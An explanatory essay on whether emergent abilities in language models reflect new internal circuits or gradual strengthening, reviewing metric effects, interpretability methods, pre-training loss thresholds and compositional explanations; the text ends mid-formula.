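# Do emergent abilities of language models rest on new internal mechanisms?

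## What would show that an emergent ability rests on a new mechanism?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. As developers build larger models and train them on more text, the average quality of these predictions improves smoothly and fairly predictably. Particular abilities can improve much less smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) answered 1% of the questions correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8%, and one with 175 billion answered 80%.

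*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition in general use, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance. The same pattern can appear within a single training run when researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. An ability's onset is the scale, number of training steps or loss at which performance first rises above chance.

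The scale at which an ability appears can differ between model families. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, arithmetic rose above chance at 13 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 but only at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change they had suggested.

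It is much less clear why abilities appear this way, and there are two competing kinds of explanation. Training may build an internal mechanism that smaller or less trained models lack, so that the ability appears when the mechanism starts to work. Or the parts may exist well before the ability appears and strengthen gradually until their effect is visible in the output. Benchmark scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, partly because the way researchers compute a score can itself produce a jump.

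### Sharp curves from smooth improvement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sharp curves come from harsh metrics such as exact match, which gives a point only if every token of an answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L.

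A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets a ten-token answer entirely right about once in a thousand attempts, since 0.5 to the tenth power is about 0.001. At a per-token accuracy of 0.9 the exact-match score is about 0.35, and at 0.99 it is about 0.90. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls smoothly from 5 to 1 to 0.1. Raising per-token accuracy by one percentage point adds about 0.02 percentage points to the exact-match score when per-token accuracy is 0.5, and about 4 when it is 0.9. On a test of a hundred questions, the weakest of these models would most likely score zero, and anyone reading the plot would think it could not do the task at all. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, so the formula gives the shape of the curve better than its exact height.

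Multiple-choice tests are strict in a different way. A model earns the point only when the correct option has the highest probability, so a close second earns nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case. If a hidden score rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, and the benchmark reports only whether that score exceeds a threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the hidden score rises smoothly.

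Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they graded by exact match, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or change to reach the right answer, and performance rose smoothly with model size. With enough test questions to detect rare successes, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Over 92% of the abilities claimed there appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice grading.

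The argument is strong for arithmetic, though Berti and colleagues dispute even that. They point out that if the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but is off by 7,000. They also object that the plot with extra test questions uses a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Their example of a jump under a continuous metric, one that can register partial progress, is weaker because it uses BLEU scores for French-to-English translation. BLEU compares runs of words with a reference translation, and Schaeffer and colleagues had already shown by simulation that it reacts sharply to small changes in per-token error. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides firmer evidence, because jumps on two large multiple-choice benchmarks persisted when the score was the probability of the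 correct answer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the harsh metric rather than the smooth one, and that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after the harsh metric has jumped.

However, every metric in this dispute scores outputs, which limits what the dispute can show about mechanism. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities, and per-token accuracy could rise smoothly even if the model had developed a new internal mechanism. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) concludes that an abrupt change in a metric does not by itself establish a new capability, and that researchers have to find out what changed in the network's internal representations.

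### How researchers look inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the running total, called the residual stream, as a shared channel. At any depth, it equals the original token vectors plus all the updates from earlier layers. A layer makes two kinds of update. Its attention module moves information between positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the updates are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and observe the effect.

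The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a vector called a query for the current position and a vector called a key for each token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that token. These weights, which sum to one, are the head's attention pattern. A separate set of learned parameters determines what information the head copies from each token. The head mixes this information in proportion to the attention weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

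A circuit is a small set of components that together compute a given behaviour. The standard example is continuing a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the last time. In small two-layer transformers, an attention head in the first layer marks each position with the identity of the token before it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, then attends from the second B to the position marked "preceded by B", which holds C, and raises the probability of C. The induction head cannot do this without the first head's marks.

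Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at a given layer. They record the model's activations, the internal values it computes on each input, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether a column of an addition sum produces a carry. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it. A sufficiently flexible probe can also learn to compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations, so careful studies add control tasks.

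Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher deletes the component's contribution, or overwrites it with an uninformative value, and measures how far performance drops. A drop means that the behaviour depends on the component. No drop is harder to interpret, since models often have redundant pathways that can take over. The researcher can also do the reverse, keeping a proposed circuit intact and corrupting everything outside it, to see whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so even a good circuit usually leaves some of the variance unexplained.

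Activation patching takes an internal value from one run of a model and inserts it into another. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.82 after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and 0.02 after "The Colosseum is in". The researcher reruns the Colosseum sentence with the output of one head copied from the Eiffel Tower run, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.62. The patch has recovered 0.60 of the 0.80 difference, or 75%, which is strong evidence that the head carries the relevant fact. Researchers can also patch between two checkpoints of the same model, running both on the same sentence. This comes closer to testing for a new mechanism, because it shows whether a component from after the ability's onset can give the ability to the model from before it.

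### Two accounts and what they predict

The new-mechanism account holds that training forms a new circuit around the onset of an ability, and that this circuit causes the ability. The strengthening account holds that the parts behind the ability exist before the onset and grow gradually until their effect shows in the output. Every circuit in a trained model is new in a trivial sense, because training starts from random weights. The accounts differ on whether the parts already do their job, weakly, while the model still scores at chance.

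| Test | New-mechanism account | Strengthening account |
|---|---|---|
| Probes before the onset | Probes fail to recover the intermediate results that the ability needs | Probes recover them early, and better with each checkpoint |
| Ablation before the onset | Removing the parts that later matter changes nothing, even under a continuous metric | Removing them slightly lowers the probability of the correct answer |
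| Patching later values into an earlier checkpoint | One component or a small group brings most of the ability with it | Many components each bring a modest gain |
| Attention patterns over training | The decisive heads begin to attend to different tokens near the onset | The same heads attend to the same tokens, with growing weight |

Ablation before the onset is a much stronger test than probing. A probe that succeeds before the onset fits the strengthening account but does not rule out a new mechanism. The model may have computed the information for another purpose, and the part that uses it for the task may appear only at the onset. Early ablation tests whether the existing parts already contribute to the right answer.

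Patching between checkpoints comes closest to an experiment on the onset itself, but its results can be hard to interpret. A value from a late layer of the later model may already contain the finished answer, so inserting it into the earlier model shows very little. The researcher has to transfer something narrower, such as an attention pattern. A failed transfer is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues report that the directions in which a model encodes its features keep drifting after their meaning has settled, so an earlier checkpoint may be unable to use a value from a later one. They also describe cases in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm persists. A head that performs a function for the first time is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism, since another head may have performed the same function earlier.

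### Why the shape of the curve does not decide

A sharp curve is not enough to show a new mechanism. In the ten-token example, the exact-match score rises from almost nothing to 90% even though nothing new appears. An ability that requires several skills at once can likewise jump while each skill improves smoothly. Something similar can happen among a model's components. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, their contributions largely added up, and the sharp transition came only from the sum.

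A new mechanism can form without producing a sharp curve. A new circuit that matters for one question in twenty will move a benchmark by a few points at most. Averaging over models can also hide a jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) examined two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no classic sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling would smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families, so the result is weak evidence about any one family. Sometimes the mechanism changes while the ability stays the same, as when attention heads that serve one function in a model's use of examples come to serve another.

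Internal change and visible change can also happen at different times. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Barez and colleagues describe the case of addition modulo a fixed number in most detail. There, the circuit that computes the general answer grew gradually during the long plateau in the test score. The score jumped only when that circuit became dominant and training removed the competing memorising parts. By the definitions above, this favours the strengthening account of the onset, although the entire circuit formed during training. It is uncertain how much this applies to large language models, because the usual grokking experiments involve small datasets, many passes over the same data and strong pressure towards small weights.

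In a mixed case, one new part completes a mechanism that already exists. Suppose a model has long had a head that marks each position with the preceding token, but the induction head that uses those marks forms only at the ability's onset. Ablating the induction head would destroy the ability, and supplying it early would bring the ability forward, as the new-mechanism account predicts. Probes would also find the marks long before the onset, as the strengthening account predicts. Each account would be right about a different part of the circuit, so choosing one label for the whole would be a matter of wording. Experiments can still measure how much of the circuit predates the onset and test whether adding the missing part alone produces the ability.

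### Should emergence mean more than a jump?

Some researchers define emergence so that it requires internal evidence. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) calls a capability emergent only if the model learns some structure of the process that generated its data, and if the capability improves nonlinearly at the same time as the model learns that structure. The structure should help with several tasks, so a sudden gain on one narrow test is not enough.

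Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, start from complexity science and drop the requirement of a jump altogether. In physics, they argue, emergence means that a system admits a new and simpler description which still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics describes water by a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, and an engineer who has these can ignore the positions of the molecules. The bulk quantities are coarse-grained variables, and they "screen off" the detail beneath them. For a language model the equivalent would be a small number of internal variables that explain and predict what the model does without reference to individual weights and activations. They say that the term usually applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

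1. Scaling: as generic components increase in number, a new internal organisation arises that has a simple description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. Compression: the model forms compressed internal representations and uses them to become more accurate or more efficient.
4. Novel bases: the model finds a set of elements, a kind of internal alphabet, with which it encodes regularities.
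5. Generalisation: what the model acquires on one task serves it on different tasks.

They hold language models to a high standard because training adjusts every component separately on an enormous body of human text. Training may therefore have in effect programmed an impressive ability into the model piece by piece, leaving no simpler way to describe it. They also say that when a program starts to work only once its last control loop is in place, its performance jumps discontinuously, but the jump does not make the gain emergent. This bears directly on the mixed case.

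Krakauer and colleagues' example of a possible internal model is a transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The transformer formed a representation of the board without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about the case because another study described the supposed board model as a large bag of heuristics, and because they think the evidence that the representation causes the transformer's predictions is weak.

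This standard does not cleanly separate the two accounts. A circuit that strengthens gradually from early in training could meet it if a few variables summarise what the circuit does, while a circuit that forms abruptly at the onset could fail it, for instance if it amounts to a large table of memorised cases. A study can therefore find evidence for a new mechanism without finding evidence for emergence in the sense of complexity science, or the reverse.

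Researchers do not yet agree on the standard. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) also argues that the disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the internal dynamics. He concludes that the abilities are genuinely emergent, but he argues by analogy with other complex nonlinear systems and does not identify a mechanism for any particular ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, calls for a consensus on what evidence would be sufficient and expresses doubt that seemingly discontinuous curves are enough.

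Berti and colleagues turn the demand of Krakauer and colleagues into three questions about any ability: whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks it, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. A circuit screens off the weights if, once its state is known, the weights add nothing to a prediction of the behaviour. Interpretability research has begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities. But Berti and colleagues' survey, which includes work from 2026, finds that most of the 137 emergent abilities Jason Wei and his co-workers catalogued in 2022 remain untested against this standard. The handful is also unlikely to be a representative sample, because interpretability studies, according to Barez and colleagues, often report on hand-picked examples and on capabilities where their method happens to perform well.

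## What does a threshold in pre-training loss show?

Pre-training is the main stage of a language model's training, and the pre-training loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. The loss is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the token that comes next, so lower is better. At a loss of 2.2, the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about e^(−2.2), or 0.11.

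Loss is in some ways a better measure than size of how much a model has learned. A large model trained on little text and a small model trained on much more can use the same amount of computation, but they will usually end with different losses. A small model can also outperform a large one. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outperforms GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, because Meta trained it on more text and filtered that text better.

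In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. In models of different sizes, performance on several tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Whether this means that something new forms inside a model at that point depends on how reliable the threshold is and whether models with equal loss have equal abilities.

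### Twelve tasks plotted against loss

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. All three had the same architecture and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 datasets, which cover six kinds of task in each language.

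| Task | English dataset | Chinese dataset | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered from memory | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improves from the start |
| Choosing the likely continuation of an event | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improves from the start |
| Questions about a given passage | RACE | C3 | Improves from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improves from the start |
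| School, college and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until about 2.2 |

On every dataset, the points from the three models fell on a single curve. The rank correlation between loss and score, which would be −1 if every fall in loss brought a higher score, was −0.996 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag. It was weaker on the exams, at −0.80 for MMLU and −0.83 for C-Eval, as expected if the score fluctuates around chance for much of training. When the researchers plotted the same scores against computation instead of loss, the three models followed different curves on most tasks.

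On MMLU, accuracy stayed near 25%, the chance level for four-option questions, until the loss fell to about 2.2. As the loss fell further, accuracy rose gradually, without a jump.

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run differs slightly from a finished model, because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end of training. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and timed the learning rate of each to reach its minimum on the last token. These models also largely fell on shared curves of performance against loss, but all 28 stayed close to chance on the exams and the word problems. They therefore support the general link between loss and ability, but only three training runs support the claim that models of different sizes rise above chance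 at the same loss.

Du and colleagues could not fill this gap with other developers' models. They read losses and scores for four sizes of LLaMA off Meta's published graphs, and for each task most of the points fell on one curve. Early in its training, the largest model did worse than smaller models at the same loss, possibly because of how Meta smoothed its graphs. Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, also showed one curve per task. But even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta published no training curves for LLaMA on those tests. The only other thresholds come from the original three models, which showed a clear bend on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

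Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks with a threshold are simply harder. RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but RACE scores improved from the start, so the format is unlikely to be the whole reason for the delay on MMLU. The answers to RACE questions are in the passage, whereas MMLU requires knowledge of many subjects, such as law, history and computer science.

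### Does the threshold survive a continuous metric?

All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look sudden, so Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Like accuracy, it stayed at chance while the loss was above the threshold and rose once the loss fell below it. The other was the Brier score, a measure of error, so lower is better. It was already falling before the loss reached the threshold, which looks like the hidden progress that the strengthening account predicts.

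To compute the Brier score for one question, a researcher compares the model's probability for each option with 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is wrong, squares the differences and adds them up. The final score is the average over all questions. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

on every question. Now take a model that always puts all its probability on option A. In MMLU each letter is correct equally often, so this model scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 1 + 1 = 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. Neither model has learned anything that connects the questions with their answers, but one has half the error of the other.

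If a model gives the same four probabilities for every question, its average Brier score is 0.5 plus the sum of the squares of those probabilities. That sum is smallest when all four are equal, which gives a score of 0.75. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.7 and the other options 0.1 each scores 1.02. So a model that slowly loses an early preference for one letter will improve smoothly from 1.5 towards 0.75 while it is still guessing. In the results of Du and colleagues, the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The probability of the correct option averages 0.25 for every model that ignores the question, so it does not improve while a model is only guessing.

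Du and colleagues used the same argument to dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that emergence disappeared on four BIG-Bench tasks under the Brier score. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest model would do better than guessing. This reading is plausible, but it depends on whether they are right about the division.

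A model can also have a Brier score above 0.75 without guessing. An overconfident model that puts all its probability on one option, and is right 30% of the time, scores 1.4 even though it does better than chance. Accuracy and the probability of the correct option both stayed flat on the exams, which is stronger evidence for a threshold.

Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the exams. They scored GSM8K by exact match, so the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues still stands for the word problems. The flat part of the curve could also include a small early gain. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of its accuracy is roughly 0.4 percentage points, and a gain of half a point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

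### From a loss threshold to a model size

Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They rescale performance so that guessing counts as 0. For an emergent ability, performance is then 0 when the loss L is at or above a threshold η. Below η, performance is f(L), which rises as L falls.

This definition also covers abilities that appear with size. When the amount of training text is fixed, research on scaling laws has found that loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

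L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, N0 sets the scale, and α determines how quickly the loss falls. The ability appears when L(N) drops below η, which means that (N0/N)^α must be smaller than η − L∞. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives N0/N < (η − L∞)^(1/α), so the threshold size is

N = N0 (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose, for illustration, that L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.25. A threshold of 2.2 leaves a gap of 0.5, and the model needs 0.5^(−4) = 16 times N0 parameters. A threshold of 2.1 leaves a gap of 0.4, and the model needs about 39 times N0. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 therefore makes the required model about 2.4 times as large, so several abilities that appear at "about 2.2" could appear at quite different model sizes. If the threshold were 1.7 or lower, no model would reach it on that amount of text.

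More training text lowers L∞. If it fell to 1.6 in this example, a threshold of 2.2 would require only about 7.7 times N0 parameters. This could partly explain why arithmetic appeared at a smaller size in GPT-3 than in LaMDA, although the two families also learned from different text.

The formula assumes the threshold. If performance bends at some loss, the formula predicts a sudden onset at some model size, whether the bend comes from a new circuit, gradual strengthening or the choice of metric.

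The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to models outside this set. Loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. If one tokenizer's tokens average four bytes and another's average three, two models that predict the same text equally well will have losses of 2.2 and 1.65. More predictable text, such as repetitive web pages, also lowers the loss without any gain in ability. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a correction for the tokenizer.

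### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for loss as a predictor. It plots the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on ordinary text against their loss on the correct answers to tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU. The points follow smooth power-law curves. Changing the training text moved models to a different curve, but changing their size, context length or optimiser settings made little or no difference. Changing the tokenizer, or switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, usually made little difference too. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss should therefore have similar losses on these tests.

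The curves also stayed smooth below the onset of an ability. Mamba never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers fell along the usual kind of curve. This seems to favour the strengthening account, but as Du and colleagues argue about similar results, a falling loss on the correct answer does not show that a model can distinguish it from the wrong ones. As a model gets better at predicting text in general, it may assign higher probability to all the options.

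In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the link between loss and ability the perplexity-capability correspondence, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss. They rely on this link to draw conclusions about large models from experiments on small ones, provided the training text stays the same.

An older experiment shows that models with nearly the same loss can differ internally. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained models to fill in hidden tokens until the loss came close to that minimum. On text from an artificial grammar, an ordinary transformer reached a loss of 3.204. A second, trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks, reached 3.206. A probe recovered one grammatical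 property with 49.2% accuracy from the first model and 42.3% from the second. The researchers also considered a hypothetical lookup table that holds exactly the right probability for every token. Its loss was the lowest possible, 3.196, but a probe on its probabilities reached only 39.7%.

Loss depends only on a model's predictions, so models that arrive at the same predictions in different ways have the same loss. Du and colleagues reply that these differences matter only near the minimum loss, which large language models are far from reaching. They also point out that Liu and colleagues measured ability with probes and further training, not with prompts. Their reply was fair in 2024, but later work has found similar differences in models far from that minimum.

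Some of this evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding computation per token. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. Adding experts steadily lowered the pre-training loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as it fell. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, adding experts improved scores up to a point and then lowered them, even though the loss kept falling. This decline persisted after reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, and when the researchers took the most common answer from 128 attempts. At equal loss,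 models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics.

These results match the division that Du and colleagues found. Their models improved from the start on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but on GSM8K they improved only once the loss fell below a threshold. The metric does not explain the reversal, since Nakamura and colleagues also saw it in the loss on the correct answers. Du and colleagues said their study did not cover models with routers, but Nakamura and colleagues also found that changes in learning rate and initial weights produced similar gaps when the number of experts stayed fixed.

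Changing a single training setting can lower a model's loss without improving its abilities. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Models with lower loss generally did better on later tasks, but in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss sometimes did worse than one with higher loss.

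Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more sceptical in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to tell or improved suddenly. This result is weaker evidence against a loss threshold than it seems, because they tested whether scores follow a simple curve that researchers can extend to larger models, and even a clean threshold at a loss of 2.2 would fail that test.

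A more serious problem for the threshold is that the relation between loss and task scores depends on the text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and his co-authors compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. The relation also depends on details of the test. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as loss decreased in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, where the questions had more answer choices.

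Loss thus predicts ability well among models with the same training text and a similar design. It is less reliable for mathematics than for recalling facts. A threshold found in one set of models may occur at a different loss, or be less sharp, in another.

### What each account makes of a shared threshold

Du and colleagues did not look inside their models, and average loss is a poor substitute because it combines everything a model has learned about every kind of text. Suppose that a new circuit helps with one token in 10,000 and cuts the loss on those tokens from 4 to 1. The average loss then falls by only 0.0003, which is too small to see on a graph. A smooth fall through 2.2 is therefore no evidence that no new circuit formed.

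If emergent abilities rest on new mechanisms, the shared threshold suggests that the exams and the word problems all need some component that forms at a loss of about 2.2. The component would have to be very general, because the exams mostly test knowledge and the word problems test multi-step calculation. It would also have to form at the same loss in models of quite different sizes. That is possible if the component can form only after a model has learned easier things, and learning them lowers the loss to roughly that level.

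The strengthening account can explain a shared threshold without a component common to all the tasks. On this account, loss roughly tracks overall progress, and hard tasks stay at chance for longer because they need many parts to work well at once. Tasks of similar difficulty would therefore rise above chance at a similar loss. The rough agreement between thresholds is also less striking because the four datasets cover only two kinds of task. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is a Chinese test of the same kind as MMLU.

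Changing the training text could help test whether the thresholds share a common component. Suppose developers add more mathematics, and GSM8K scores begin to rise at a higher loss than before, measured on the same held-out text. If one component causes all the thresholds and the extra mathematics makes it develop earlier, MMLU scores should also begin to rise at a higher loss. If only the GSM8K threshold moves, the thresholds probably coincided by accident. Even if both thresholds move, the test would not show whether the common component appeared at the onset or had been growing for some time.

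Berti and colleagues relay a proposal that thresholds arise because heavy memorisation delays the development of more general abilities. Du and colleagues make a related comparison with grokking, suggesting that a model may already have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while it is still far from fitting its training text as a whole. Both ideas are compatible with a general circuit that grows during the flat part of the curve, as in modular addition, but neither is supported by a measurement of such a circuit in the models that Du and colleagues trained.

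Researchers have examined the internals of much smaller models in which an ability appears suddenly. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 2.4 million parameters on interleaved pieces of several number sequences, each with its own hidden rule. A label shows which sequence is about to resume. To predict the first item after the label, the model has to use the label to recall the right sequence. For later items it can recognise the sequence from the numbers it has just seen.

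Predictions of the later items improved early in training. The error on the first item stayed high for much longer and then dropped sharply, after about 15 million training examples when the context held one sequence and about 25 million when it held five. The researchers measured squared error, a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the drop. When they substituted the label of a different sequence, the error on the first item rose sharply at the stage where it normally fell, while predictions of later items hardly changed. They also removed links between components to test which connections each prediction needed, and found entirely separate circuits for the first and second items. Checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, showed a similar gap between the first and second tokens of answers in a translation task.

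In this case, the sudden onset does coincide with a separate circuit. But when the task became harder, the onset moved from 15 to 25 million examples, even though the model had to use the label in the same way. Abilities that appear at different points in training can therefore depend on the same mechanism. The circuit could also have been growing before the onset, while its effect on the error was still too small to see, so finding it in the trained model does not show that it was absent earlier.

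## How can abilities jump while the total loss falls smoothly?

In the models that Du and colleagues trained, scores on exams and word problems stayed at chance and then rose, while the pre-training loss fell steadily. Researchers have offered two explanations. The first is composition. If a task needs several skills at once, the chance of success is roughly the product of the skill levels, so it can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply even though each skill grows gradually. The second is that a model learns many small skills, each abruptly but at different times, so the jumps average out in the total loss.

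If an ability combines skills that improve gradually, no new mechanism has to form when the ability appears, which fits the strengthening account. But if a model learns many small skills abruptly, new mechanisms could also form, perhaps thousands of them, each with too small an effect to be visible in the total loss.

### A task that needs three skills

Suppose a model solves a word problem only if it understands the text, picks the right calculation and carries it out correctly, and that errors at the three stages are independent. Suppose also that the model's success rate at each stage rises by 20 percentage points every 10,000 training steps.

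| Training steps | Understanding the text | Picking the calculation | Calculating | Average skill | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 35% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |
| 30,000 | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 12.4% |
| 40,000 | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70% | 34.1% |
| 50,000 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% | 72.7% |

The share of problems solved rises by less than 3 points between the first two rows and by almost 39 between the last two. Improving one skill raises this share only through problems where the model gets the other two right. At 10,000 steps the model picks and calculates correctly on 0.5% of problems, so better understanding can add very little. By 50,000 steps that figure is about 77%, and the same improvement in understanding adds much more. The success rates multiply, as they do for exact match on a ten-token answer, but here they belong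 to different skills, and the model needs all of them even when its answer is a single token.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of the success rate rises from −7.2 to −3.6 between the first two rows, but only from −1.1 to −0.3 between the last two. If composition from gradual skills explains the jump, the log-probability of the correct answer should therefore improve well before the onset.

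Multiplication does not always make a curve steeper, though. If the model already interprets every text correctly and always picks the right calculation, its score equals its skill at calculating, so a sudden jump in the score must come from a sudden jump in that skill.

### Composition in image models

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on diffusion models, not language models, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Diffusion models generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. Each image in the study showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained the models on four of the eight combinations and then tested whether they could generate the other four. The hardest was the small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

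Three classifiers graded the shape, colour and size of each generated image, and the researchers multiplied the three probabilities to get a score. For the small blue triangle, this score jumped late in training, while an additive score for the same images rose smoothly. The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by its 4th pass through the training data. Around the 20th pass, it began to use blue in new combinations that differed from the training images in one property, and around the 40th it began to draw the small triangle in blue.

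The two scores differ partly because one of them is calculated by multiplication. The model also learned colour much later than shape and size, so the jump came mostly from that one skill rather than from all three improving together. The model could use blue in other new combinations about 20 passes earlier, so applying a skill in a more distant combination seems to take further learning. The classifiers were applied only to finished images, so their results could not show whether a new circuit formed. Okawa and colleagues found a similar order with a fourth property, and to some extent in photographs of faces, but they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

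They also offer a simple formula. If a model has a probability p of learning each of n basic abilities at every step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

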